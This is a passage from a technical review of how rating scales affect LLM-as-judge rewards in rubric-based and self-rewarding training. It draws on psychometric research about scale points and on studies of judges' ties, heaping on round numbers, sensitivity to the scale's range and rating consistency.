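Many projects now build rewards from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Two answers can still tie, even with a long rubric, because different combinations of criteria can add up to the same total.

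Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, counted these ties while training two small models on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per group. When the judges scored answers using separate true-or-false verdicts, 26–38% of answer pairs tied, depending on the model, judge and subject, but only 3–8% of groups tied completely. The two figures can differ widely. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 54% of the pairs tie, but the model can still learn from the group which two answers were worse.

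Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced tied pairs in all eight settings, but it didn't always improve the trained models. Ratings led to a higher average test score in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and in only three of eight with the weaker one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The stronger judge's ratings matched reference judgments less closely than its true-or-false verdicts did, so greater accuracy doesn't explain its gains. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to finer and more stable rewards.

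Telling the judge to give its verdict without writing a critique also produced many more ties, as did telling it to assess all the criteria in a single call. The table shows the largest increase in tied pairs from each change, both for the model Qwen3-1.7B. Each row gives scores on two test sets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Tied pairs | All-tied groups | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
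| No critique (GPT-OSS-20B, medicine) | 35% → 69% | 6% → 39% | 0.261 → 0.262 | 0.321 → 0.323 |
| One call for all criteria (Qwen2.5-3B, science) | 26% → 64% | 3% → 34% | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.516 → 0.494 |

In the first case, more than a third of the groups gave no signal, yet the trained model performed just as well. In the second, a similar increase in ties came with a small drop in performance. Ties may not have caused that drop, because assessing all the criteria at once also generally made the weaker judge less accurate and more likely to answer "true". The tie counts cover only the first 80 training steps of one run, while the test scores average several runs. Even so, the first case suggests that doubling the tie rate doesn't necessarily damage training.

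#### Breaking ties with the pattern of verdicts

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) tried to remove ties without asking the judge for finer scores. Their method borrows from exam statistics, where two students with the same number of correct answers may have solved different questions. It estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply that criterion separates good answers from poor ones. The reward is the quality level that best explains the full pattern of verdicts, so two answers that each meet three out of five criteria can receive different rewards.

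Across four datasets and three models, the method left 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than adding up points did. Its room for improvement was limited because 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, and two answers with identical verdicts on every criterion still get identical rewards.

At least some of the new distinctions were stable. When Yazdani and colleagues had the judge assess the same answers again, the share of pairs that stayed separated and in the same order was on average 5.4 percentage points higher with a version of the method than with adding up points.

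The new reward's effect on training varied by model. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but lowered it by 0.2 points on Qwen3.5-2B. Each result comes from one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain may be partly due to chance.

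## What does research on human rating scales say about the number of points?

Psychologists have debated the number of points on a rating scale for about a century. In 1924 Symonds argued for seven because agreement between raters was best at about that number (Preston and Colman, 2000, *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*). Later researchers have recommended anything from two points to more than 20. They disagree partly because they measured success in different ways, and a scale can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

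### Reliability, validity and discriminating power

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from error. If $\sigma^2_{\text{obs}}$ is the variance of the scores and $\sigma^2_{\text{err}}$ is the part due to error, then

$$
\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{obs}} - \sigma^2_{\text{err}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{obs}}}
$$

Researchers can't observe the error directly, so they estimate reliability from how consistent the ratings are. Test–retest consistency is the correlation between scores from the same raters on two occasions. Internal consistency, usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, is how closely answers to several questions about the same thing agree.

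Validity is how well scores reflect what they are meant to measure. Researchers often test it by correlating the scores with a separate criterion. Discriminating power is how well the scores separate people or things that differ.

A judge that gives every answer a 4 is perfectly consistent but has no discriminating power. Scoring answers only by their length is also consistent and separates most of them, but the scores are not valid measures of quality.

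Van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, studied a scale on which patients in the Netherlands report how often they have had symptoms of distress, choosing from five options. Practitioners then usually merge the top three options into one. Merging hardly changed validity, as correlations with other measures fell by less than 0.02. But for patients with medium or high distress, the standard error of measurement rose by 0.10 to 0.25, on a scale where patients' standard deviation is about 1. A ceiling effect in a judge's scores could go unnoticed in the same way, because the overall correlation with quality might stay high.

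### How finely people can judge one thing at a time

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments on "absolute judgment", in which people identify a stimulus without another to compare it with. A judge doing single-answer scoring has a similar task. In one experiment, listeners assigned a number to each tone they heard. They made no mistakes with two or three different tones and few with four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more.

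Miller expressed such limits in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. The listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits however many tones the experimenter used, enough to tell about six pitches apart without error. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for saltiness. Across all the attributes Miller considered, the limits averaged 2.6 bits, which Miller equated with about 6.5 categories, and ranged from 3 to 15 categories.

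A scale from 0 to 5 can also carry 2.6 bits, but only if the judge uses all six scores equally often. In the earlier bell-curve example, 59% of answers score 4 and 25% score 5, so the scores carry at most 1.4 bits, about as much as a scale with two or three equally used points.

Offering more numbers did not raise the limit on how much information people's answers carried. In an experiment by Hake and Garner, observers judged the position of a pointer between two marks. In one version they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other only with the positions that could occur. Their answers carried about 3.25 bits of information about the pointer's position in both versions.

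Changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 barely changed the number of bits, so listeners made finer distinctions when the range was narrow. People who could distinguish five high tones in one series and five low tones in another could not distinguish all ten in a single series. The judge in self-rewarding training faces something like the combined series, because it uses one scale for the answers to every prompt, even though each pair only requires ranking two answers to the same prompt.

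These limits apply to a single attribute. When tones varied in six attributes and listeners rated each one separately, their ratings together carried 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 categories. People can also exceed these limits by comparing stimuli with each other. Miller suspected that the frequent appearance of the number seven in psychology was only a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and he did not claim to have found a law about rating scales.

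### Scales from two points to a continuous line

*The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale* (Cox, 1980) reviewed 80 years of this research. It separates scales that measure the things people rate from scales that measure the people themselves. A judge's scores are the first kind because they measure answers, whereas much of the research concerns the second kind, such as scales for personality or attitudes. According to van Bebber and colleagues' summary of the review, extra points can carry more information, but they add noise if raters can't use them properly. Cox found no single number that suits every purpose, but considered two or three points too few and more than nine not worthwhile.

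Preston and Colman tested the effect of the number of points by giving the same people eleven scales. The 149 respondents, mostly students, each rated five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as its cleanliness. They rated all five on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one from 0 to 100, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

| Points | Test–retest correlation | Cronbach's alpha | Criterion validity | Discriminating power |
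|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 23.7 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 23.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 23.4 |

Criterion validity here is the correlation with the respondent's overall rating of the place. Discriminating power is a t statistic that compares respondents who gave the highest overall ratings with those who gave the lowest.

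The 101-point scale was among the best for validity and discriminating power, but its test–retest correlation was significantly lower than those of the eight- and nine-point scales. Respondents seem to have used the extra points, but somewhat differently the second time. Most of the other differences were small. None of the differences in alpha or criterion validity was statistically significant, and the six-point scale did not differ significantly from any longer scale on any measure in the table. The criterion was also fairly weak because it came from the same person and questionnaire.

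In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, Simms and colleagues (2019) instead randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to complete a 44-question personality test with either 2 to 11 options per question or a slider. Scales with two to five options were less precise than those with six, but adding more options or using a slider didn't improve precision further. Correlations with outside criteria didn't follow this pattern, so the gain in precision didn't bring a matching gain in validity. Simms told Gambini (2019), in *Strongly agree*, that people can't make distinctions as fine as a slider allows.

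The results of the newest large study, *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), partly conflict with these findings. In the study, 3,434 Taiwanese students answered ten questions about each of six kinds of career interest, using formats from five points to a continuous line. For interest in practical work, reliability rose from 0.63 with five points to 0.73 with seven and 0.77 with nine. It then stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 up to 20 points, and reached 0.84 with 101 points and with the line. On average, the gains slowed at 7.6 points, but the 101-point scale and the line were the most reliable formats for all six kinds of interest.

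Yang, Sung and Chou suggest that earlier studies underestimated continuous scales by sorting responses into categories before analysing them. Their own study measured reliability but not validity, and stable rating habits can also make scores more reliable. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that differences in how people use a scale account for up to 25% of the variation in scores. Some of the extra reliability may therefore reflect how students use the scale rather than what interests them.

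### How coarse scales lower correlations

Rounding loses information even when the rater makes no mistakes. Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper, in *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact* (2009), measured this loss in a simulation. They generated pairs of continuous values with a known correlation, divided each variable into equal intervals, and recalculated the correlation. Each condition used 100,000 pairs and 30 repetitions. The table shows the results for a true correlation of 0.50.

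| Points on each scale | Correlation after grouping |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.485 |
| 8 | 0.468 |
| 6 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.406 |
| 2 | 0.333 |

The loss was smaller when only one of the two scales was coarse. With six points on one and 20 on the other, the correlation was 0.469.

Random error lowers correlations too, and the attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

$$
r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}
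$$

Aguinis and colleagues give an example from research on workplace surveys. One scale, with a reliability of 0.87, measured whether people thought survey data were put to good use, and another, with a reliability of 0.92, measured whether they liked filling in surveys. The observed correlation was about 0.30. Correcting for random error, by dividing by $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.92}$, or 0.895, gives an estimated true correlation of 0.34. Correcting only for the coarseness of the two five-point scales also gives 0.34, so in this example coarseness lowered the observed correlation about as much as random error did.

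Adding more questions reduces random error, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but it doesn't necessarily undo rounding. A person whose true position is 4.4 will choose 4 on every question if nothing else varies, and so will someone at 3.7. In a second simulation, which used interchangeable questions and error-free answers, the correlations were nearly the same whether each scale had 2, 7 or 15 questions. In a real questionnaire, people vary in their answers and some questions are easier to agree with than others, so the person at 4.4 would probably choose 5 more often than the person at 3.7. Similarly, averaging a judge's repeated ratings can recover a difference only if that difference sometimes changes the rating.

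### Which points people actually use

People rarely spread their ratings evenly. MeasuringU's *Do people use all response options* reports 975 answers to a question about how likely people were to recommend a company, on a 0-to-10 scale. Respondents used every point at least once, but three quarters chose 7 or higher, and 24% chose 10. Two respondents picked at random would give the same rating about 16% of the time, compared with 9% if people had used all eleven points equally.

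The number of points on a scale partly determines how often crowding at the top becomes a ceiling effect. In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?*, Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024) gave a personality questionnaire to samples of 893 and 1,213 people and found ceiling and floor effects more often with two or three options.

Other habits also reduce the number of points in use:

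- **End-point avoidance:** some raters hold back the highest and lowest scores, perhaps in case something better or worse comes along. On a scale from 0 to 5, a rater who never uses the ends has only four scores left.
- **Extreme responding:** other raters favour the ends. In MeasuringU's data, 15 people chose 0 and only two chose 1.
- **Heaping:** on a scale from 0 to 100, people tend to answer in round numbers. Someone who uses only multiples of ten has eleven scores, and gives 70 to things that deserve 68 and 73.

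Some people also choose the middle of a scale when they are unsure or want to finish quickly, and Simms gives this as a reason to prefer an even number of options. MeasuringU's counts are consistent with this habit, since 74 people chose 5 and 24 chose 4.

The number of points a questionnaire offers can therefore be well above its scale resolution. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes an analysis of PROMIS, a collection of health questionnaires for patients. When a question had more than six options, the analysts typically had to merge two or more of them to make their statistical model fit.

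A continuous line stops people from favouring round numbers but adds another error, because they can't place a mark exactly where they intend. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2022), in *Accuracy and precision of responses to visual analog scales*, describe an experiment in which eight people copied marks onto blank 10-centimetre lines. The standard deviation of their placements ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres, depending on the position, even though they had just seen the correct position and didn't have to form an opinion.

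### From questionnaires to preference pairs

Questionnaires usually add up answers to many questions, while self-rewarding training relies on one overall score for each answer. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much the adding contributes. If one question has reliability $\rho_1$, the total of $k$ comparable questions has reliability

$$
\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}
$$

Yang, Sung and Chou used ten questions to measure interest in practical work. On the five-point scale, the questions had a combined reliability of 0.626, which implies a reliability of only about 0.14 for a single question. On the 101-point scale, the combined reliability was 0.835, which implies about 0.34 for a single question. These estimates don't apply directly to a judge, partly because the ten questions concern different activities, whereas repeated ratings of an answer concern the same text. But they show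 that a whole questionnaire can be highly reliable even when single ratings are very unreliable.

Finer scales also helped short questionnaires more than long ones. In a simulation by Yang, Sung and Chou with 200 respondents, replacing a three-point scale with a continuous one raised reliability from 0.810 to 0.856 for 11 questions, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 for 61 questions. A single score should therefore keep benefiting from more points beyond the six or seven usually considered enough, if the rater can make use of them.

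Preston and Colman measured validity and discriminating power using the sum of five questions, so each format allowed more possible scores than its number of points. Six points per question gave 26 possible sums. Two points per question gave six, as many as a 0-to-5 scale, and this format was among the worst they tested. Yuan and colleagues' additive prompt resembles the two-point format, although its later points build on the earlier ones and the judge gives only the total.

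#### Differences within one prompt

Survey researchers also compare groups of people who differ from each other far more than one model's answers to the same prompt do. In Preston and Colman's test of discriminating power, one group had given overall ratings above 80 out of 100 and the other 25 or less. A scale that separates those groups may still give the same score to four answers from one model.

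Reliability depends on this spread. In the bell-curve example, where quality has a standard deviation of 0.6, if the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.3, its reliability across all answers is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.80, ignoring rounding. If only 26% of the variance in quality lies between answers to the same prompt, as in Landesberg's scores, reliability within a prompt is 0.094/(0.094 + 0.09), or about 0.51. Reliability is lower within a prompt because the answers differ less in quality while the judge's error stays the same.

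Rounding has a similar effect even without random error. Across all answers in the example, whole-number scores correlate at 0.89 with underlying quality. Among answers to one prompt with a mean quality of 4.0, the correlation falls to 0.66. It is 0.80 at a mean of 4.5, where a rounding boundary divides the answers in half, and 0.48 at a mean of 5.0, where nearly all score 5. A high correlation across a mixed test set therefore doesn't show that the judge can rank answers to the same prompt.

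*On the use of Likert-type scales in multilevel data* (2007) found a related distortion by simulating groups of people who answer a single question. Common formats, such as five points, substantially underestimated the share of variance between groups. The ends of the scale also cut off more of the variation within groups whose true scores were very high or very low. If we treat the answers to one prompt as a group, the loss at the top of the scale is the ceiling effect described earlier.

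#### Response styles and human error

Habits in using a rating scale cause less trouble for preference pairs than for surveys. In a survey, a 4 from a cautious person may mean the same as a 5 from a generous one, so comparing their scores can give the wrong order. In self-rewarding training, the same judge scores all four answers. If it raises every score by the same amount, avoids the ends of the scale or rounds to certain numbers, it can tie answers of different quality but can't put the worse one ahead. A habit that depends on the answer, such as giving longer answers higher scores, can still reverse a pair.

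The lower consistency of the 101-point scale may not carry over to language models either. Preston and Colman's respondents answered 55 questions about the same shop or restaurant, then answered them again at least a week later, so boredom, forgetting and changes of opinion could have affected their ratings. A judge that rates an answer again in a fresh prompt doesn't have its earlier rating, and it writes a number rather than marking a line. Its inconsistency comes from random sampling and the wording of the prompt, so we can't infer from the human results how well a language model would use 101 points.

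## Does a finer scale give a language model finer judgments?

A language model judge can write any of 101 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but it may not use them all, and its scale resolution depends on which ones it uses. Rating consistency separately limits how fine its judgments can be. If the same answer gets 82 on one attempt and 88 on the next, a three-point difference between two answers means little.

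### Points offered and points used

Early evidence comes from *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, and the models almost never used the range from 1 to 60. The values 90 and 95 were far more common than neighbours such as 92, and there were smaller peaks at other round numbers, the same heaping that survey researchers find in people's answers.

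In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found the preference for multiples of five in the probabilities behind the written score. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 99, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each, and the numbers next to them only 0.002 each. Newer models also leave most of a long scale unused. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 wrote only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100.

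A difference in scores may not reflect a difference in quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 scored answers on a ten-point scale. Compared with human scores, its ratings fell into only three groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so a 7 and a 9 meant much the same thing.

Studies disagree about which scale makes a language model's ratings agree most closely with people's. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate summaries and measured the rank correlation with expert ratings, averaged over four aspects of quality. The correlation was 0.34 on a five-point scale, 0.43 on a ten-point scale and 0.38 on a 100-point scale. Dividing the five-point scale into thirds, which allows 13 scores, gave 0.41. The TrustJudge method, by contrast, benefited from a 100-point scale.

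Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six LLM judges with twelve human raters on three scales. Agreement was highest on 0–5 (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 gave the highest agreement instead. Two features of the study explain part of the conflict with the earlier result. All raters could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale was potentially as fine as 0–100. The agreement measure also falls when a judge scores everything too high, whereas a rank correlation does not.

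### Thirteen ranges for the same answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed nothing but the range. GPT-5-mini wrote answers to benchmark questions and then scored those same answers under thirteen ranges, with identical criteria each time. The baseline was 0–5. Other ranges were conventional, such as 0–10 and 0–1000, or deliberately odd, such as −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. To compare them, the researchers converted every score $S$ to a position between 0 and 100:

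$$
S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} \times 100
$$

Across the twelve other ranges, 14.2% of ratings differed from the baseline by more than 10 normalized points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding to a whole number on the baseline's 0-to-5 scale shifts a score by at most 10 normalized points, so rounding alone can't explain these differences.

The table pools the paper's counts across six benchmarks. The last column gives the average score on one of them, Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The baseline average there was 97.4.

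| Range | Moved by more than 10 | Moved by more than 20 | Average on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 4.3% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 93.9 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 4.9% | 97.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 5.7% | 94.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 7.5% | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 6.5% | 89.9 |

A 0–1000 scale has almost a hundred times as many whole numbers as a 0–10 scale, yet the two differ from the baseline about equally often. Average scores are lower on the longer scales, which suggests that the judge deducts a few points from answers that would have received full marks out of 5. This could separate some answers that would otherwise tie at the top.

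The type of task mattered too. The share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points was 19.9% on four benchmarks that call for judgment, such as writing and following detailed instructions, and 11.8% on four with checkable answers in mathematics, science and programming. The groups overlap, though. Arena-Hard, which calls for judgment, had a rate of 9.9%, lower than the 14.6% for competition mathematics.

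Kim and colleagues set the judge's sampling temperature to zero to limit random variation, but they did not score the answers twice on the same range, so some of the change between ranges may be ordinary inconsistency.

#### Favourite numbers and awkward maximums

A further experiment used a 0–100 scale as the baseline and found that the position of a scale's maximum could matter far more than the width of its range. On a scale of 0.74–1.48, 16.0% of ratings moved by more than 10 points from the baseline. Widening the range to 0.74–15.74 reduced that share to 9.6%, but on a scale of 6.2–7.2 it was 81.5%.

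The raw scores explain this. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave a 5 in 78.9% of cases. On the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, its most common score was 7.0, at 58.5%. After conversion, 7.0 becomes 80, while a 5 out of 5 becomes 100. The judge seems to have chosen a familiar number near the top without fully adjusting to the unusual limit.

An awkward maximum isn't always disruptive. On the range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often gave 2.04 or 2.0, which both convert to values near 100. The effect also varied with language. When GPT-5-mini judged English answers under Korean instructions, the share of Arena-Hard ratings that moved on the 0.74–1.48 range rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

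#### Seventeen judges

Kim and colleagues also compared seventeen judges, using only two ranges, 0–5 and 0.74–1.48, and only science and mathematics questions with checkable answers. They measured how well each judge separated correct answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

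| Judge | AUROC | Ratings moved by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% |

Judges that were better at separating correct from wrong answers generally gave steadier ratings, but there were many exceptions. Llama-3.1-70B changed nearly all its ratings and still separated correct from wrong answers better than Qwen3-8B, which changed far fewer. Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest model gave the steadiest ratings.

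#### Two changes to the prompt

Two prompt changes were meant to make the judge use the range properly. One listed every permitted score, and the other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. The table shows the share of GPT-5-mini's ratings on the 6.2–7.2 range that moved by more than 10 points from the 0-to-5 baseline.

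| Benchmark | Range only | List of permitted scores | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Arena-Hard (user requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining the maximum score worked best where an answer can be plainly correct. The explanation aligns the ranges by getting the judge to use the top score more often. On MATH-500, 95.4% of answers then received the maximum. Many of them were correct, but in self-rewarding training on open-ended prompts, the same instruction could have the unwelcome side effect of adding ties at the top score.

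### What a change of scale does to pairs

None of the movement figures measures reversed preference pairs. Suppose two answers score 5 and 4 out of 5, which convert to 100 and 80. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the same answers score 7.0 and 6.8, which convert to 80 and 60. Both ratings have fallen by 20 points, but the preference pair is the same because an equal shift in all the ratings doesn't change their order.

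The figures can also leave out changes that matter. If two answers both score 5 out of 5, and then 96 and 93 out of 100, neither score has moved by more than 10 points, but the answers are no longer tied and now form a preference pair.

In a test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored answers from eight models on two benchmarks using six scoring ranges, and the models' ranking by average score never changed. But each average covered 500 answers, so errors on individual answers could cancel out. Self-rewarding training, by contrast, has only a few answers to each prompt.

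Wang and colleagues measured how much a judge's verdicts on individual pairs changed between a 9-point and a 99-point scale, taking each verdict from the judge's most likely scores. They counted a reversal as two changes and a switch between a tie and a preference as one, then divided by the number of untied pairs, summed over the two scales. The result would be 0% if no verdict changed and 100% if every untied pair reversed. On MT-Bench, when the judge wrote an explanation before each score, it was 12.8% for GPT-4o and 22.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

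#### Strict and lenient agreement

Whether those changes improve the pairs depends on what happens to former ties. Girrbach and colleagues tested their judges on both 1–5 and 1–10 scales. Their strict measure of agreement with GPT-4's preferences counts ties as errors, and their lenient measure counts ties as correct.

For all twelve judges, the longer scale raised strict agreement and lowered lenient agreement. Every judge therefore produced fewer ties, more correct pairs and more reversed ones.

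The table also includes Wang and colleagues' MT-Bench results, again with written explanations. The reference for these results is a unanimous human preference. The shares are approximate because they are calculated from accuracy, which gives ties half credit, and from rounded tie rates.

| Judge | Scales | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 → 1–10 | 50% → 61% | 43% → 27% | 7% → 12% |
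| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 → 1–10 | 36% → 39% | 52% → 44% | 13% → 17% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 → 1–10 | 17% → 34% | 69% → 34% | 14% → 32% |
| Average of the twelve judges | 1–5 → 1–10 | 34% → 43% | 53% → 36% | 13% → 21% |
| GPT-4o | 1–9 → 1–99 | 75% → 80% | 13% → 8% | 12% → 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1–9 → 1–99 | 62% → 70% | 25% → 14% | 13% → 16% |

Across the twelve judges, the share of correct pairs grew by 9.4 percentage points on average and the share of wrong pairs by 8.2, so the extra pairs were barely more accurate than chance. Llama 3 70B did much better, gaining about 11 correct pairs for every 4 wrong ones, while InternLM2.5 gained slightly more wrong pairs than correct ones.

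GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B look better in Wang and colleagues' results, partly because the test was easier. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs on which all the human raters agreed, and they used each judge's most likely score, whereas Girrbach and colleagues sampled scores, as self-rewarding training does.

The written explanation also mattered. When GPT-4o gave a score without one, widening the scale from 9 to 99 points barely changed its tie rate on MT-Bench, from 21% to 22%, and lowered its accuracy from 80.5% to 78.4%. This is likely because the model gives many of the extra numbers almost no probability, so its most likely score is still one of a few numbers.

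### How closely repeated ratings agree

Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate every answer ten times and counted how often a rating matched the most common one for that answer. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, a model trained to judge, matched 70–80% of the time. Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, another model trained to judge, matched 40–50% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the judges' consistency because the most common rating comes from the same ten ratings.

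In the earlier tests by Stureborg and colleagues, GPT-4's repeated ratings agreed with each other less than the ratings of different human experts did. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.587 for GPT-4 and 0.659 for the experts.

Later results vary widely, mainly because the tasks differ. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) had a model read people's comments about an experience and infer how they would rate it. Across three runs on 11,020 comments, two runs gave the same score 87% of the time and differed by more than a point in only 0.1% of cases. The right score is often clear in this task, because a complaint about the price of parking is easy to tell from an enthusiastic comment. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score plans for a spacecraft mission. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, was 0.75 for a single rating.

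A long scale can be fairly consistent if the judge builds the total from simple decisions. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model scored 435 geometry exams on a 40-point scale using 28 yes-or-no criteria. Two runs gave a student the same total in 67.5% of cases.

Answers of similar quality are a harder test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models rate 29 pairs of good answers that differed mainly in style, scoring each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The judges' average scores were 9.3 and 9.4. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When real differences are that small, if they exist at all, one whole-number rating per answer will usually produce a tie or a pair decided by chance.

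Direct comparisons are inconsistent too. When the same judges chose between the answers, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran Arena-Hard's judge without changing anything and found a different outcome on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about a point. Training depends on individual judgments, which can be unstable even when the average is stable.

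Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, score student essays. One or two ratings per essay were enough for a consistency of at least 0.80, but the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. Repeating the ratings made them more consistent, but they remained less accurate than a trained human rater's.

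The judges also differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. This difference matters little in self-rewarding training, where one judge scores all the answers to a prompt.

### Which limit is tighter?

A rough calculation puts resolution and consistency in the same units. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps, which is $1/\sqrt{12}$. Suppose the judge's random error $e$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, also in steps, and underlying quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between two scores. The chance that a rating lands on the score nearest to underlying quality is then

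$$
P(\text{nearest score}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, 1-|e|)\right]
$$

If we treat the nearest score as the most common one, agreement of 70–80% implies that $s$ is between 0.25 and 0.38, and agreement of 40–50% implies that it is between about 0.7 and 0.9. Random error is therefore about as large as rounding error for the steadiest judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested, and two to three times as large for the least steady.

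Halving the step reduces only the rounding error. If the random error stays the same size and the two errors are independent, the combined error changes as follows, measured in the original steps:

| Random error | Original step | Half the step | No rounding at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (steadier judge) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 (less steady judge) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Doubling the number of points would cut the steadier judge's error by about a fifth and the less steady judge's by about 4%. A hundred points could add little more, even if the judge used all of them. This calculation leaves out the ceiling effect, which a longer scale may reduce if the judge gives 93 instead of full marks.

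The smaller open models in these tests are limited more by inconsistent scoring than by the resolution of the scale. A ten-point scale can produce more pairs, but many of the extra pairs are in the wrong order. Stronger judges such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B can detect differences that a five- or nine-point scale hides, so resolution still limits them. Beyond about ten points, they tend to give a few familiar numbers, which limits resolution more than the length of the scale does. No study here measured both limits on a leading 2026 model, so it remains uncertain which matters more for the newest judges.

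## When does a rating error reverse a pair, and when does it only lose one?

A rating error loses a pair when it gives the better and worse answers the same score, and reverses the pair when it gives the worse answer the higher score. Rounding, random variation between ratings, and lasting biases differ in how often they cause each outcome.

A simple model keeps these sources apart. Let $q$ be an answer's underlying quality, $b$ a bias that returns every time the judge rates that answer, and $e$ a random error that is new at each rating. On a scale from 0 to 5, rounding to the nearest whole number amounts to counting cut-offs:

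$$
s = \text{how many of the cut-offs } 0.5,\ 1.5,\ 2.5,\ 3.5,\ 4.5 \text{ the value } q+b+e \text{ reaches}
$$

There is no cut-off above 4.5, so the formula also caps the score at 5. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) splits errors the same way to analyse hiring panels, peer review and juries of language models.

### Rounding alone can't reverse an order

Suppose first that the judge makes no errors, so $b$ and $e$ are zero. If answer A is at least as good as answer B, A reaches every cut-off that B reaches, so B can't get the higher score. Answers with qualities of 4.3 and 4.1, for example, both reach four cut-offs and tie.

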